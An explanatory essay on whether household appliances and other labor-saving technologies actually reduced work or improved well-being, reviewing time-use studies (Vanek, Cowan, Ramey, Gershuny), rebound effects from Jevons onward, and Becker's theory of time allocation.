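# Do labor-saving technologies make people better off, and what should AI assistants aim at as a result?

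## What counts as saving labor, and what counts as being better off?

A labor-saving technology is a tool or method that reduces the human time needed to produce a given result. Examples include washing machines, tractors, assembly robots and AI assistants, which are AI systems that answer, draft, plan or act for a particular user. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would give people far more leisure within a hundred years. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have since gathered much evidence on what people did with the time that faster tools freed. This evidence is relevant to developers of AI assistants, who have to choose an objective, meaning the measure by which they train, select or judge an assistant's behavior. Minutes saved are easy to count, but their value depends on how people use them.

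In 1945 and 1946, the US Rural Electrification Administration studied twelve farm wives doing laundry with and without electric equipment. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) reports the results. Washing a 38-pound load by hand took about 4 hours, and ironing it took another 4.5. With an electric washer, dryer, iron and water heater, washing took 41 minutes and ironing 1.75 hours, which cut the total from 8.5 hours to just under 2.5. The sample was small, and the washer was only one of several new machines, but a cut of about 70 percent leaves little doubt that the equipment saved time.

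People often slide from a fact like this one to something much larger. Four separate claims are involved:

1. Each load takes less time.
2. The household's total work time, paid and unpaid, falls.
3. Its members have more leisure.
4. They are better off.

None of them implies the next. Total work can stay where it was when a task gets faster, because people do the task more often or turn to another one. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, compared American housewives of the 1920s with those of 1965. The later group spent less time on clothing and cooking and more on shopping, travel, household management and looking after other people, and the weekly totals were very similar. (Economists disagree about how far housework fell over the whole century.)

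Less work does not always mean more leisure, either. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) estimate that Americans aged 14 to 17 did about 23 fewer hours of paid and household work a week in 2005 than in 1900. School and homework took up about 18 of those hours, and leisure rose by 5. The estimate for 1900 is rough because it rests partly on an assumption about how much housework was done by girls who were neither employed nor in school, but the growth of schooling is well documented. More leisure does not always mean a better life, since it can come from losing a job.

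People can also gain when a technology saves no time. A German household manual of 1926 compared hand-cranked, treadle and motorized sewing machines. Its figures, which Adamopoulou and colleagues reproduce, show that the treadle greatly reduced the effort of sewing without making it faster. The treadle saved no labor by the definition above, but the woman using it was presumably still glad to have it. A count of minutes also leaves out how far people walk while they work. One of the farm wives in the electrification study wore a pedometer, and the distance she walked to do a load of washing fell from 3,181 feet to 332.

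### Where a saved hour can go

Suppose a household washes and irons one 38-pound load a week, and the electric equipment cuts the time from 510 minutes to 146, freeing 364 minutes for other things. If the family starts changing shirts and sheets more often and does two loads, it spends 292 minutes on laundry and keeps only 218 of the minutes saved. Economists call this lost share of the savings the rebound, and here it is 40 percent. At three and a half loads a week, the family is back to 510 minutes of laundry, though it has three and a half times as much clean laundry as before.

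The person who does the laundry may use the time saved for more washing, for leisure such as resting or seeing friends, or for other unpaid work such as cooking more elaborate meals or minding the children. She may also take a job, and then the household receives the gain as income. Sometimes the gain goes to someone else. When a commercial laundry installs a faster machine, a worker there still works her full shift, and the owner gets more loads for the same wages. If other laundries buy the machine too, customers may get part of the saving as the laundries compete by lowering prices.

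A survey of leisure would capture only one of these uses, but people also want clean sheets, good meals and wages. If leisure stays the same, that is therefore only weak evidence that a technology did no good. The speed of a machine is also weak evidence that it made people better off.

### Drawing the line between work and leisure

Market work, which is work done for pay or profit, is fairly easy to recognize, but unpaid activities at home are harder to classify. In 1934 the economist Margaret Reid proposed a test that many researchers still use: an unpaid activity is household production if it "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services." A family can pay someone to wash its clothes, clean its floors or bathe its children, so these tasks are household production, but nobody can hire a substitute to sleep or enjoy a film. Aguiar and Hurst, in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, suggest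 defining leisure similarly, by how poorly purchases can replace the time an activity takes. Takeout food can replace time spent cooking, but almost nothing a viewer can buy replaces the time spent watching television.

The economic historian Robert Fogel instead defined a chore as whatever people must do to maintain their standard of living, whether or not they like doing it. Wood, in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects that Reid's test makes the market the standard for judging what happens outside the market. As a result, the boundary can move when new services go on sale, so that walking the dog looks more like work once dog walkers advertise.

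Another way to define leisure is to ask people what they enjoy. In the 1985 American time-use survey, respondents rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. Using these ratings as a guide, Ramey and Francis reasoned that since nearly everyone agrees paid work is not leisure, an activity people enjoy less than paid work should not count as leisure either.

| Activity | Enjoyment rating, 1985 | How Ramey and Francis classify it |
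|---|---|---|
| Playing with children | 8.8 | Leisure |
| Watching television | 7.8 | Leisure |
| Baby care | 7.2 | Home production |
| Gardening | 7.1 | Leisure |
| Paid work | 7.0 | Market work |
| Cooking | 6.6 | Home production |
| Other child care | 6.4 | Home production |
| Pet care | 6.0 | Leisure |
| Yard work | 5.0 | Home production |
| Laundry | 4.8 | Home production |

Laundry's low enjoyment rating makes it an excellent task to mechanize, but the ratings also show why the boundary between leisure and home production is disputed. People rate paid work as more enjoyable than cooking, so if enjoyment were the only test, a job would count as leisure before cooking did. They rate baby care above paid work, yet Ramey and Francis count it as home production because most surveys do not separate it from other child care. Pet care rates below paid work but counts as leisure because the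 early surveys left it out of household production. Playing with children is the hardest activity to classify, because parents enjoy it more than almost anything else on the list, but they can also pay a babysitter to do it, and sociologists usually count it as home production. If a washing machine saves a mother an hour and she spends it playing with her son, one study may count an hour of added leisure while another counts no gain, because it treats both laundry and play as home production.

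These choices change the results. Aguiar and Hurst had found a large rise in American leisure, but Ramey (2007) reworked their figures in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* She stopped counting basic child care, gardening, pet care and the care of other adults as leisure, and she treated lunch breaks at work the same way in every year, which Aguiar and Hurst had not done. These changes reduced the estimated gain for men from 6–9 hours a week to 1–4.

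Here, leisure means the time left after market work, home production, schooling and personal care, though individual studies differ in the details. Ramey and Francis subtract a fixed 77 hours for sleeping, eating and washing from the 168 hours in a week. For Americans aged 25 to 54 in 2005, they then subtract 31.3 hours of market work, 24.3 of home production and about 3 of commuting, which leaves roughly 32 hours of leisure. Because the 77 hours are fixed, if someone used a saved hour to sleep longer, their figures would count that hour as leisure.

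### Diaries and memory

These calculations depend on knowing how people spend their time, which people are poor at reporting from memory. In a recall survey, respondents estimate how many hours a week they usually spend on an activity such as housework. To answer well, they would have to remember several ordinary days, decide what counts, and add up the hours. A time diary is easier to complete because respondents only record what they did through one whole day, usually in steps of five to fifteen minutes. The entries must add up to 24 hours.

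Recalled hours have no such limit. Ramey cites several studies in which people's estimates of the time they spent on different activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours a week, though a week has only 168. The errors for paid work are smaller. In *The overestimated workweek revisited*, Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) found that American and Belgian workers estimated their hours at 5 to 10 percent more than their own diaries showed, and that people who claimed long weeks accounted for most of the excess. Recall also distorts comparisons between groups, because their errors differ. According to IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours*, American college graduates tend to overestimate their hours, while high school graduates slightly underestimate theirs.

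Part of the confusion about housework comes from comparing interviews with diaries. In 1924 interviewers in an American town asked wives how long they spent on meals and routine cleaning, and the answers averaged about 5.5 to 6 hours a day. Diaries that farm wives kept in the same decade show 3.8 hours. The women lived in different places, so the comparison is loose, but Ramey attributes the gap mainly to the method. A history of housework that began with the interviews and ended with modern diaries would show a large decline that never took place.

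Diaries can miss chores that a machine does while a person does something else, because researchers usually count only one main activity at a time. If someone reads while the washing machine runs, researchers may count that time only as reading.

### Three measures of being better off

Even a perfect diary would not show whether anyone's life had improved. Economists usually judge this by what people choose or are willing to pay for. A family that spends its savings on a washing machine presumably expects to gain from it, and economists call wants inferred this way revealed preferences. This method takes people's own decisions seriously. But a purchase reflects what the buyer expected beforehand, what the household could afford and what the neighbors already had, and the buyer may not be the person who does the washing.

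Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and a single survey question is enough to measure it. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, point out that the answer is a judgment more than a feeling. When they answer, people compare themselves with others and with their own past, and they consider purpose, which they may rarely think about day to day.

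Experienced well-being is how people feel during their activities. Some researchers measure it by giving participants a handheld device that interrupts them several times a day to ask what they are doing and how they feel. This is expensive and a nuisance to the participants, so Knabe and colleagues used a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method. Respondents first divide the previous day into episodes, from waking up to going to bed. They then rate how strongly they felt various emotions in each episode, from 0 to 10. The average of the positive ratings minus the average of the negative ones gives the episode's net affect. The score for the day weights each activity by its share of waking time:

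A = h₁A₁ + h₂A₂ + h₃A₃ + …

Here h is the share of the day spent on an activity, and A with a number is the net affect during it. A day can therefore improve because the person feels better while doing the same things or because they spend more of the day on pleasant activities. The formula assumes that people use the scale in the same way, which nobody can check directly.

Knabe and colleagues put both kinds of question to 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region in 2008. The employed rated their lives at 7.1 on average and the unemployed at 4.6, a very large gap for this kind of scale. But their average net affect over the day was almost identical, at 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed. The unemployed did feel worse during most activities that both groups shared. If the employed had kept their schedules but felt as the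 unemployed did in those activities, their score would have dropped by 0.45. The difference in schedules offset this. The employed spent nearly six hours of the average day at work, where their net affect was lower than in any other activity, including housework (in the American ratings of 1985, work had rated well above housework). The unemployed spent more of those hours with friends and watching television.

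*Time use, unemployment, and well-being* (2019) repeated the comparison with a nationally representative British survey from 2014 and 2015. The unemployed were again much less satisfied with their lives than the employed, but this time they enjoyed their days more.

How the unemployed chose to spend their time suggests that they wanted work. About a quarter of the unemployed Germans had looked for a job on the day they described, for more than two hours each on average, although job search was the activity they liked least. Some may have searched because the benefit office expected it.

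Only 15 percent of the unemployed people whom the German interviewers approached agreed to take part, and 8 percent of the people they contacted to find employees, so the sample may have been unusual. The British result makes that a less likely explanation for the German one. But neither study isolates the effect of free time. The unemployed Germans had a household income of 888 euros a month, against 2,974 for the employed, and they had also lost the status that comes with a job. A family with a new washing machine gains free time without losing income or status.

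## Did household appliances reduce housework?

Electricity, running water and appliances spread through American homes mainly between 1900 and 1950. In *Time Spent in Housework*, published in Scientific American in 1974, the sociologist Joann Vanek argued that women outside the labor force still spent "just as much time" on housework as their mothers and grandmothers had 50 years earlier, although women with jobs spent less.

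Vanek relied on time diaries that researchers had collected with money from the Purnell Act of 1925. More than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, had recorded what they did around the clock for a week. Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national survey from 1965. Ramey later went through most of the original studies and found that their results agree closely. Apart from one study that probably counted eating as housework, the averages range from 47 to 56.5 hours a week, both on farms and in towns, and in both the 1920s and the 1950s. The 1965 average is 51.8 hours. Vanek also noticed, as several of the original researchers had, that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances did as much housework as women without them.

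In her 1983 book *More Work for Mother* and her Invention & Technology article *Less Work For Mother?*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that as machines made chores lighter, families stopped paying other people to do them. She had no doubt that the machines removed drudgery, and thought nobody who had scrubbed sheets by hand without hot running water would want to do it again. But between 1910 and 1920 the number of household servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. In 1918 General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it did not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. A housewife who bought one and let the maid go spent more time cleaning carpets than before, even if the machine was fast.

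In the early 1900s many families, including some very poor ones, paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. The electric washer drove both out of business, because a family could buy the machine once and did not have to pay the housewife for her labor. Families who had always done their own washing began to wash more as standards of cleanliness rose. Cowan puts the average time spent on laundry at 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

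Cowan counted the car as a household appliance too. Once housewives could drive, grocers, bakers and butchers stopped delivering, and doctors stopped making house calls. Housewives made those trips instead, and they also drove children who would once have walked.

Ramey estimates that servants did an average of about eight hours of work a week per American household in 1900 and one hour by 1950. In the 1920s a businessman's wife in Muncie, Indiana, told interviewers, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid." But there were never enough servants for the loss of them to be the whole explanation. In 1910 at most one household in eleven could have had a full-time servant. About 90 percent of the rural families in the largest set of 1920s diaries had no hired help, and the housewives in those families already worked about as long as housewives did in 1965.

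Cowan also argued that husbands and children had less housework to do once nobody had to chop wood, carry water or beat rugs. If so, most of that decline must have come before the 1920s, because by then husbands were doing only two or three hours a week, and their hours rose afterward. Studies of schoolchildren found that they did about as much housework in the 1920s as in the 1990s.

### The Lebergott error and Ramey's estimates

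Many economists believed that housework had fallen steeply, and most of them relied on the economic historian Stanley Lebergott. He estimated that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, not counting care of the family. Ramey checked his sources. The main one was a 1917 dissertation by John Leeds, who had surveyed 60 fairly prosperous Pennsylvania families. The housewives in these families did 56 hours of housework a week on average. Other family members and hired help did another 46, for a household total of 102. Lebergott had read the wrong table and taken hours from the household total as the housewife's own. His second source, the writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, had assumed her numbers for a made-up example.

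Without those figures, little evidence remained for a steep fall before 1965. But Vanek's comparison also had a weakness, because the women in the early studies were not typical of the country. The economist Glen Cain suggested that the busiest women might have declined to keep diaries, and that the farm wives who did keep them might have had higher status and fewer children than most. Ramey answers that busy people are more likely to take part in time-use surveys. She adjusted the early figures statistically to account for the other differences.

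She began with tables that the home economist Maud Wilson had compiled in the 1920s from the diaries of about 500 housewives. The tables group the women by where they lived, the ages of their children and their schooling. From these groups Ramey estimated how a married housewife's weekly hours, H, depended on her circumstances:

H = 44.1 + 1.9C + 16.9B + 6.9P + 6.1E

Here C is the number of children. B is 1 if the youngest child is under a year old, P is 1 if the youngest is between one and five, and E is 1 if the woman never went to high school. B, P and E are otherwise 0. A baby added about 17 hours a week, far more than anything else in the equation. Ramey also tested electricity and plumbing and found that they made almost no difference.

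Ramey then put national averages for each census year into the equation. In 1900 the average housewife had 1.94 children. The youngest child was a baby in 13 percent of homes and between one and five in 31 percent, and she assumed that 95 percent of housewives had not gone beyond elementary school. The equation gives about 58 hours of housework for 1900 and 52.5 for 1960. More than two-thirds of the decline comes from the spread of high schools, although it is not obvious why schooling should shorten housework.

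The equation assumes that women in the same circumstances did the same amount of housework throughout the period, so that appliances made no difference to the total. Ramey checked this against the 1965 survey, which found 51.8 hours, very close to the 52.5 for 1960. She also ran the test in reverse, using an equation estimated from the 1965 data to predict the hours of the women in Wilson's study. It predicted 51.8 hours, and the women did 52.7. These matches are good evidence that total hours hardly changed for comparable women, but the machines could still have saved time that new tasks then used up.

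The early evidence for everyone else is thinner. The figures for husbands come from records their wives kept, and the figures for single working women come mainly from a survey of office workers, teachers and nurses in the early 1930s. The table gives Ramey's estimates of home production in hours per week.

| Year | Married housewives, 18–64 | All women, 18–64 | All men, 18–64 | Whole population |
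|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 58.0 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 16.4 |
| 1930 | 54.0 | 43.2 | 6.0 | 17.2 |
| 1965 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| 1975 | 43.5 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| 1985 | 42.4 | 28.4 | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| 2005 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Over the century, the time housewives spent on housework fell by about 13 hours a week. The average for all women fell by almost 18 hours, partly because many more women had jobs, and women with jobs do less housework. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week, which made up for most of the decline among women.

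Average housework time for the whole population rose by about two hours, mainly because the population grew older. Children under 18, who do little housework, were 40 percent of Americans in 1900 and 25 percent in 2005. Households also shrank by 44 percent, but the hours of housework per household fell by only 38 percent, so hours per person rose slightly.

Living arrangements also affect how much housework people do. Single women with jobs did about 7 hours of housework a week in 1930 and 18 in 2005. In 1930 more than 90 percent of them lived with relatives or as boarders, and their mothers or landladies did most of the work.

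The two-hour rise is too small to rely on. Ramey recalculated the 1900 figures with much higher estimates for men, single working women and unmarried women at home. These changes would add 2.6 hours to the average for adults under 65, or about an hour and a half for the whole population, which would remove most of the rise. But no plausible correction would produce a large decline.

### Cooking and cleaning fell while shopping and care grew

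Vanek had worked from published summaries of the 1920s diaries. Archivists and researchers have since recovered many of the originals from the US National Archives, and *Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016) compared them with modern diaries of rural women. The original diarists had given their names and addresses, so the researchers could find more than 93 percent of them in the census and learn about their households. Over 85 years, the time women spent on cooking and cleaning kept falling, and more time on child care and shopping offset only part of the decline. Gershuny and Harms argue that this refutes Vanek.

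Ramey's comparison of housewives in the 1920s and in 1965 shows the same pattern. The next table breaks down their weekly hours by task. Households averaged just over four people in all three groups.

| Task | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and washing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Washing, ironing, sewing and mending | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
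| Looking after children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The town housewives spent a combined 40.7 hours on food, cleaning and clothing in the 1920s and 32.9 in 1965, a fall of about a fifth. Care, shopping and the rest grew by 7.3 hours, which offset nearly all of that fall. So Vanek was right about the total up to 1965, and Gershuny and Harms are right that the older chores shrank. The sociologist Allison Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, concludes that the answer depends largely on how researchers define housework. A narrow definition that covers only food, cleaning and clothing is suited to testing whether appliances sped up the chores they were meant for, but working out whether women had more time for themselves requires counting driving and child care too.

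Appliances did not account for all the time saved on the older chores. Time spent on clothing care fell by more than four hours a week between the 1920s and 1965, but by Cowan's figures laundry took slightly longer in 1964 than in 1925. If both sets of figures are roughly right, almost all the decline was in sewing and mending, because families were buying clothes they had once made at home. Prepared food probably had a similar effect on cooking. Cleaning took as long in 1965 as in the 1920s, despite the vacuum cleaner. An early experiment suggests that vacuum cleaners did not save much effort either. A home economist measured a student's metabolism and found that the student used more energy vacuuming a carpet than sweeping it with a hard broom, though the vacuum cleaner removed more dirt.

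Gershuny and Harms give technology a larger role. They used a statistical method that separates changes in women's circumstances, such as having fewer children or a paid job, from changes in how women in similar circumstances spend their time. Most of the shift was of the second kind, and they attribute part of it to labor-saving equipment. The method cannot measure how large that part is, because it groups washing machines with ready-made clothes and new ideas about raising children. Their result is more compatible with Ramey's than it first appears. She found that schooling and family size could account for the small fall in total hours before 1965, but large changes in parts of a total can offset each other and leave it stable.

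British diaries show the same split. *Time for the family* (Gershuny, 1997) reports that women aged 20 to 60 spent 117 minutes a day preparing food in 1961 and 65 minutes by the mid-1990s. Domestic work also fell among women without jobs, so employment was not the only cause. Over the same years, time spent on child care roughly doubled, and mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on it than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Parents had come to believe that children needed more of their attention, and they no longer let children travel alone. Shopping also took longer, because local shops that served customers at the counter and delivered had been replaced by large self-service stores on the edge of town, which were cheaper to run.

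### The sudden fall after 1965

Housewives' hours of housework fell fastest after most American households already had access to washing machines and vacuum cleaners, which suggests that appliances were not the main reason for the decline. By 1941, 52 percent of households had a washing machine or could use one in their building, and by 1960, 70 percent had a vacuum cleaner. Yet housewives' hours fell by only about six between 1900 and 1965, and then by eight between 1965 and 1975. They barely changed after that.

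A change in survey methods is an unlikely explanation, since John Robinson helped run both the 1965 and 1975 surveys and tried to keep the categories comparable. Smaller families explain little of the fall. When Ramey compared housewives with similar families and education, she still found a decline of about seven hours a week. Laundry and clothing care fell by three hours, cooking and washing up by two, and shopping, management and other tasks by 1.6. Cleaning fell by only half an hour, and child care did not change. Men took over little of the work, since their hours rose by only about one a week. The average for all adults under 65 fell by four hours a week, the clearest drop in total housework of the century.

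Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester did more to cut housework than washing machines and vacuum cleaners. In time trials with farm wives in the 1940s, ironing took up most of the laundry time that remained once the women had electric equipment, so a polyester shirt that needed no ironing could save more time than a better washing machine. Cowan points out that no-iron fabrics also made the household wash larger, because people began washing clothes at home that they had previously sent out. But her last figure for laundry time is from 1964, just before the decline began.

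Ownership figures may also overstate how early families had modern machines. The first automatic washer went on sale in 1938, and most families could not afford one until after the Second World War. Many washing machines in 1941 still required someone to feed each wet piece through a wringer and hang it up to dry. Some of the time saved after 1965 may have come from better versions of machines that families had owned for decades.

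Ramey also suggests two social causes, the birth control pill and the women's movement. Women who no longer saw housekeeping as their main duty might have done less of it. If so, it is slightly odd that time spent on clothing and cooking fell so much while time spent on cleaning hardly changed, but women may have given up ironing first because they disliked it most. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

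### Comparing homes with and without appliances

Most of this evidence compares one period with another, and much besides appliances changed between the 1920s and the 1970s. A more direct approach is to compare households that own an appliance with households that do not. *Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) did this using a 1997 Australian survey that recorded how people spent their time and which appliances they had at home. It found that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work, and that some were associated with more of it.

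Gershuny replied in the same issue of the *British Journal of Sociology* with *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). He accused the Australian researchers of mistaking differences between people for changes over time. Suppose one family cooks elaborate meals and spends 60 minutes a day on dishes, while another eats simply and spends 25. If the first family buys a dishwasher and cuts its time to 40 minutes, a survey would show it spending 15 minutes a day more on dishes than the family without one, even though the machine saves it 20 minutes a day. Families with a lot of housework have the most reason to buy appliances, so comparing families with and without them can easily hide a real saving.

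Gershuny's objection is sound, and it also applies to some of Vanek's evidence. In the 1920s, women with electricity and plumbing probably had larger houses and more possessions to look after, which may be why their hours were no shorter. Ramey describes a wartime study in small Mississippi towns, in which Black and white housewives both did about 53 hours of housework a week, although most of the Black families had no water supply in the house. These equal hours don't show that running water saves no work, because poorer families had smaller homes and got less done in the same time, and carrying water left fewer hours for everything else.

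Recent studies of ownership have the same problem, even when they are large and careful. *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) used a 2023 survey in which 12,979 married women described the previous day activity by activity. The analysis covered cooking, cleaning, shopping and similar chores, but not direct care of children and adults. After adjusting for income, education, household members' ages and neighborhood wealth, the paper found that women with a cooking stove spent about 38 fewer minutes a day on these chores than women without one.

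In Egypt, automatic washing machines made no clear difference to housework overall, though women who worked outside the home did about 26 fewer minutes of chores a day if they had one. Women with microwave ovens did about 15 minutes more a day than women without, probably because families that own one differ in ways that the adjustments missed, not because microwaves create work. Women with dishwashers also did more housework, but fewer than 2 percent of households own one, so that estimate means little.

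Even the result for stoves is hard to interpret. Almost 95 percent of Egyptian households have a stove, so the households without one are a small and unusual comparison group. About 23 minutes of the difference was in cleaning and only 7 minutes in cooking. An open fire makes more soot to clean up, but homes without stoves may also be harder to keep clean for other reasons.

Assaad and Ragab acknowledge this weakness. To isolate the effect of an appliance, they looked for a factor that affected a family's housework only by changing whether the family owned one, but they found none that suited Egypt. They also describe how this method can go wrong. Earlier researchers had used ownership among single women in the same American state to estimate how appliances affected married women's employment. When the economist Munro applied the method to Brazil, he got much the same result for televisions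 as for washing machines. Televisions do no housework, so the estimates probably reflected something else about the places where people owned more appliances.

The Chinese government offered rebates on appliances, so some families bought them because the price had fallen, not because they had more housework than their neighbors. This makes the program better evidence of whether appliances save time at home than any comparison of owners with non-owners. According to Assaad and Ragab, the economists Tewari and Wang found in 2021 that the program increased ownership and reduced housework, mostly for women.

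The rebate study does not contradict the American record, because it mainly measures what happens to the families that buy the machines. But some of the changes Cowan described affected everyone. American grocers stopped delivering once enough of their customers had cars, so families without a car had to carry their shopping home.

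## How can a faster tool leave working hours unchanged?

The time a family spends on a chore is the time each unit takes multiplied by the number of units it does. For laundry, if t is the time per load and Q is the number of loads a week, the weekly hours are

H = t × Q

A faster machine lowers t, but the family may then do more loads, because each one costs it less time. Economists measure the strength of this response with an elasticity, e. When t falls by 1 percent, Q rises by about e percent. If e is the same at every speed, Q is proportional to t^(−e), and multiplying by t shows that

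H is proportional to t^(1 − e)

Hours therefore fall if e is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. The table shows what happens when a new tool halves the time per unit.

| e | Amount done | Hours spent | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% | 41% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% | 183% |

For small improvements, the rebound, or the share of the saving that is lost, equals e. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2008) derive the equivalent result for energy in *The rebound effect*. In the earlier laundry example, e was about 0.55 for the family that went from one load to two, and 1 for the family that went to three and a half.

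The value of e can change as people get more of what they want. A family that used to wear each shirt for a week may do far more washing once it has a machine. Once everyone has a clean shirt every day, an even faster machine will probably not add much washing.

### Jevons and the coal supply

The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about fuel in *The Coal Question* (1865). He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect more efficient engines and furnaces to make Britain's coal last longer, as many people hoped. The coal an industry uses is the number of works times the average amount each burns. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron gets cheaper and the trade more profitable, so customers buy more iron and investors build more furnaces. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two thirds, while total coal consumption rose tenfold.

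Those figures mean iron output grew at least thirtyfold. If cheaper smelting had caused all of that growth, e would have been about 3, but demand for iron was probably growing for other reasons too. Efficiency can also create new uses. Jevons wrote that Thomas Savery's early steam engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." It wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it.

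He supported his case with a comparison to labor-saving machinery. New machines put people out of work at first, he wrote, but lower prices raise demand so much that the trade often ends up employing more people than before. His example was seamstresses, many of whom were earning more than ever since the sewing machine arrived.

Jevons made an exception for homes, which burned about a third of the coal. He thought that if families put up with smaller fires, most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations. But he was describing families who accept a colder room, not families who get a better stove. Modern estimates do find a rebound when households get better equipment. *Living up to expectations* puts it at 63 percent for gas, 53 percent for electricity and 46 percent for vehicle fuel. These figures include the energy needed for whatever else people buy with their savings,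 though most of the rebound comes from using more of the cheaper service. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, warn that estimates vary enormously. Still, a rebound of about half is well below what Jevons described in industry, where total use rose.

Energy use is only a rough guide to time use, because a family can buy more gas, but the number of hours in its week is fixed. Any extra time it spends on laundry has to come from something else.

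### Exchanging housework for paid work

People can also spend the time they save on chores doing paid work, which leaves their total work unchanged. Ramey uses a simple model to show when this happens. A household divides its time among paid work, housework and leisure. It buys some things, such as clothes, and produces others at home, such as dinners and clean rooms, by combining appliances with its own labor. It earns an hourly wage of w, and using appliances costs q.

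The result depends on how easily appliances can replace labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If appliances become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, the household uses about ε percent more of them for each hour of housework. When the household makes the best use of its time and money,

paid hours / home hours = r + (1 + r) × k × (w/q)^(ε − 1)

Here r is how much the household values bought goods relative to homemade ones, and k reflects how much appliances contribute to home production. Cheaper appliances raise w/q, and so does higher pay. There are three cases:

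- If ε is above 1, hours move from housework to paid work.
- If ε is exactly 1, the balance does not change.
- If ε is below 1, hours move from paid work to housework.

Suppose r, k and w/q all start at 1 and the household works 60 hours a week in total. The formula gives three paid hours for each hour of housework, so the household does 45 hours of paid work and 15 hours of housework. Now suppose the cost of appliances halves.

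| ε | Housework afterward | Paid work afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| 1 | 15 hours | 45 hours |
| 0.5 | 17.6 hours | 42.4 hours |

The total is 60 hours in every row. Under Ramey's assumptions about what people want, the household always spends the same share of its time on leisure, so cheaper appliances only move work between the home and the job. The household still gains, because it can have more goods of both kinds.

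When appliances get cheaper, households have a reason to let machines do more of the housework, but they also want more homemade goods, because those become cheaper to make. The first effect is likely to be stronger for a dishwasher, which replaces labor easily because it can run while everyone is out. A sewing machine produces nothing unless somebody sits at it, so if it gets cheaper, the family may mainly respond by sewing more.

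Housework did not decline while appliances were spreading, which the economic historian Joel Mokyr called the "Cowan Paradox." Ramey replies that there is no paradox, because standard theory allows housework to rise, fall or stay the same. The theory is therefore hard to refute with data on hours alone, and hours must be measured well to show which of the three happened.

Ramey also cites the economists Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan, who set ε to 1 and asked instead how people combine homemade goods with bought ones. In their model, better home technology increases paid work only if the two kinds of goods are complements, meaning that people want more of one when they have more of the other. A family with a washing machine might buy more clothes and work longer to pay for them. If the goods are substitutes, paid work falls. A family that can cook dinner quickly has less reason to eat in restaurants,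 so it needs less money. Washing at home seems to have been a substitute, since families who bought an electric washer stopped paying commercial laundries.

Some economists believe that appliances did lead more women to take jobs. Between 1960 and 1970, the share of married American women with jobs rose from 33 to 43 percent, and the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11 to 28 percent. Steven Lugauer and colleagues attribute much of the increase in employment to the appliances, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Number of working women increased due to appliance ownership* (2011). The effect is hard to measure, because a woman with a job also has more money for a dryer and more reason to want one. Lugauer doubts that housework fell much. He compares appliances to cars and planes, which led people to go farther without spending less time traveling.

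### Why time feels scarcer as people get richer

Technology at work affects employees mostly by raising their hourly pay, which pushes their hours in two opposite directions. Suppose a woman earns $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, and her pay rises to $25. She can now earn her old $800 in 32 hours, so she can afford to take a day off. Economists call this the income effect. But each hour off now costs her $25 in pay instead of $20, which gives her a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

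Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, applied the same reasoning to everything people do outside their jobs. He described the household as a small factory that combines goods with time. The full cost of a meal is the price of the ingredients plus what the cook could have earned in the time it took. Suppose a stew needs $5 of ingredients and two hours of attention, while a steak needs $20 and 20 minutes. The stew is cheaper for someone who earns $6 an hour ($17 versus $22), but the steak is cheaper for someone who earns $30 an hour ($30 versus $65). Becker noted that Americans were accused of wasting food and being stingy with time, and he thought both habits made sense in a country where pay was high relative to the price of goods.

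The size of the rebound also depends on how much of the full cost is time. If a load of laundry takes $3 worth of time and $3 worth of soap and hot water, halving the time reduces the full cost by only a quarter. A faster tool should therefore have less effect on how much of a task people do when most of the cost is money.

By Becker's reasoning, faster tools at home have the opposite effects to higher pay. They make time-consuming pleasures take less time, which is a reason to choose more of them and do less paid work. They also make the household better off, so it wants more goods and has to earn the money for them.

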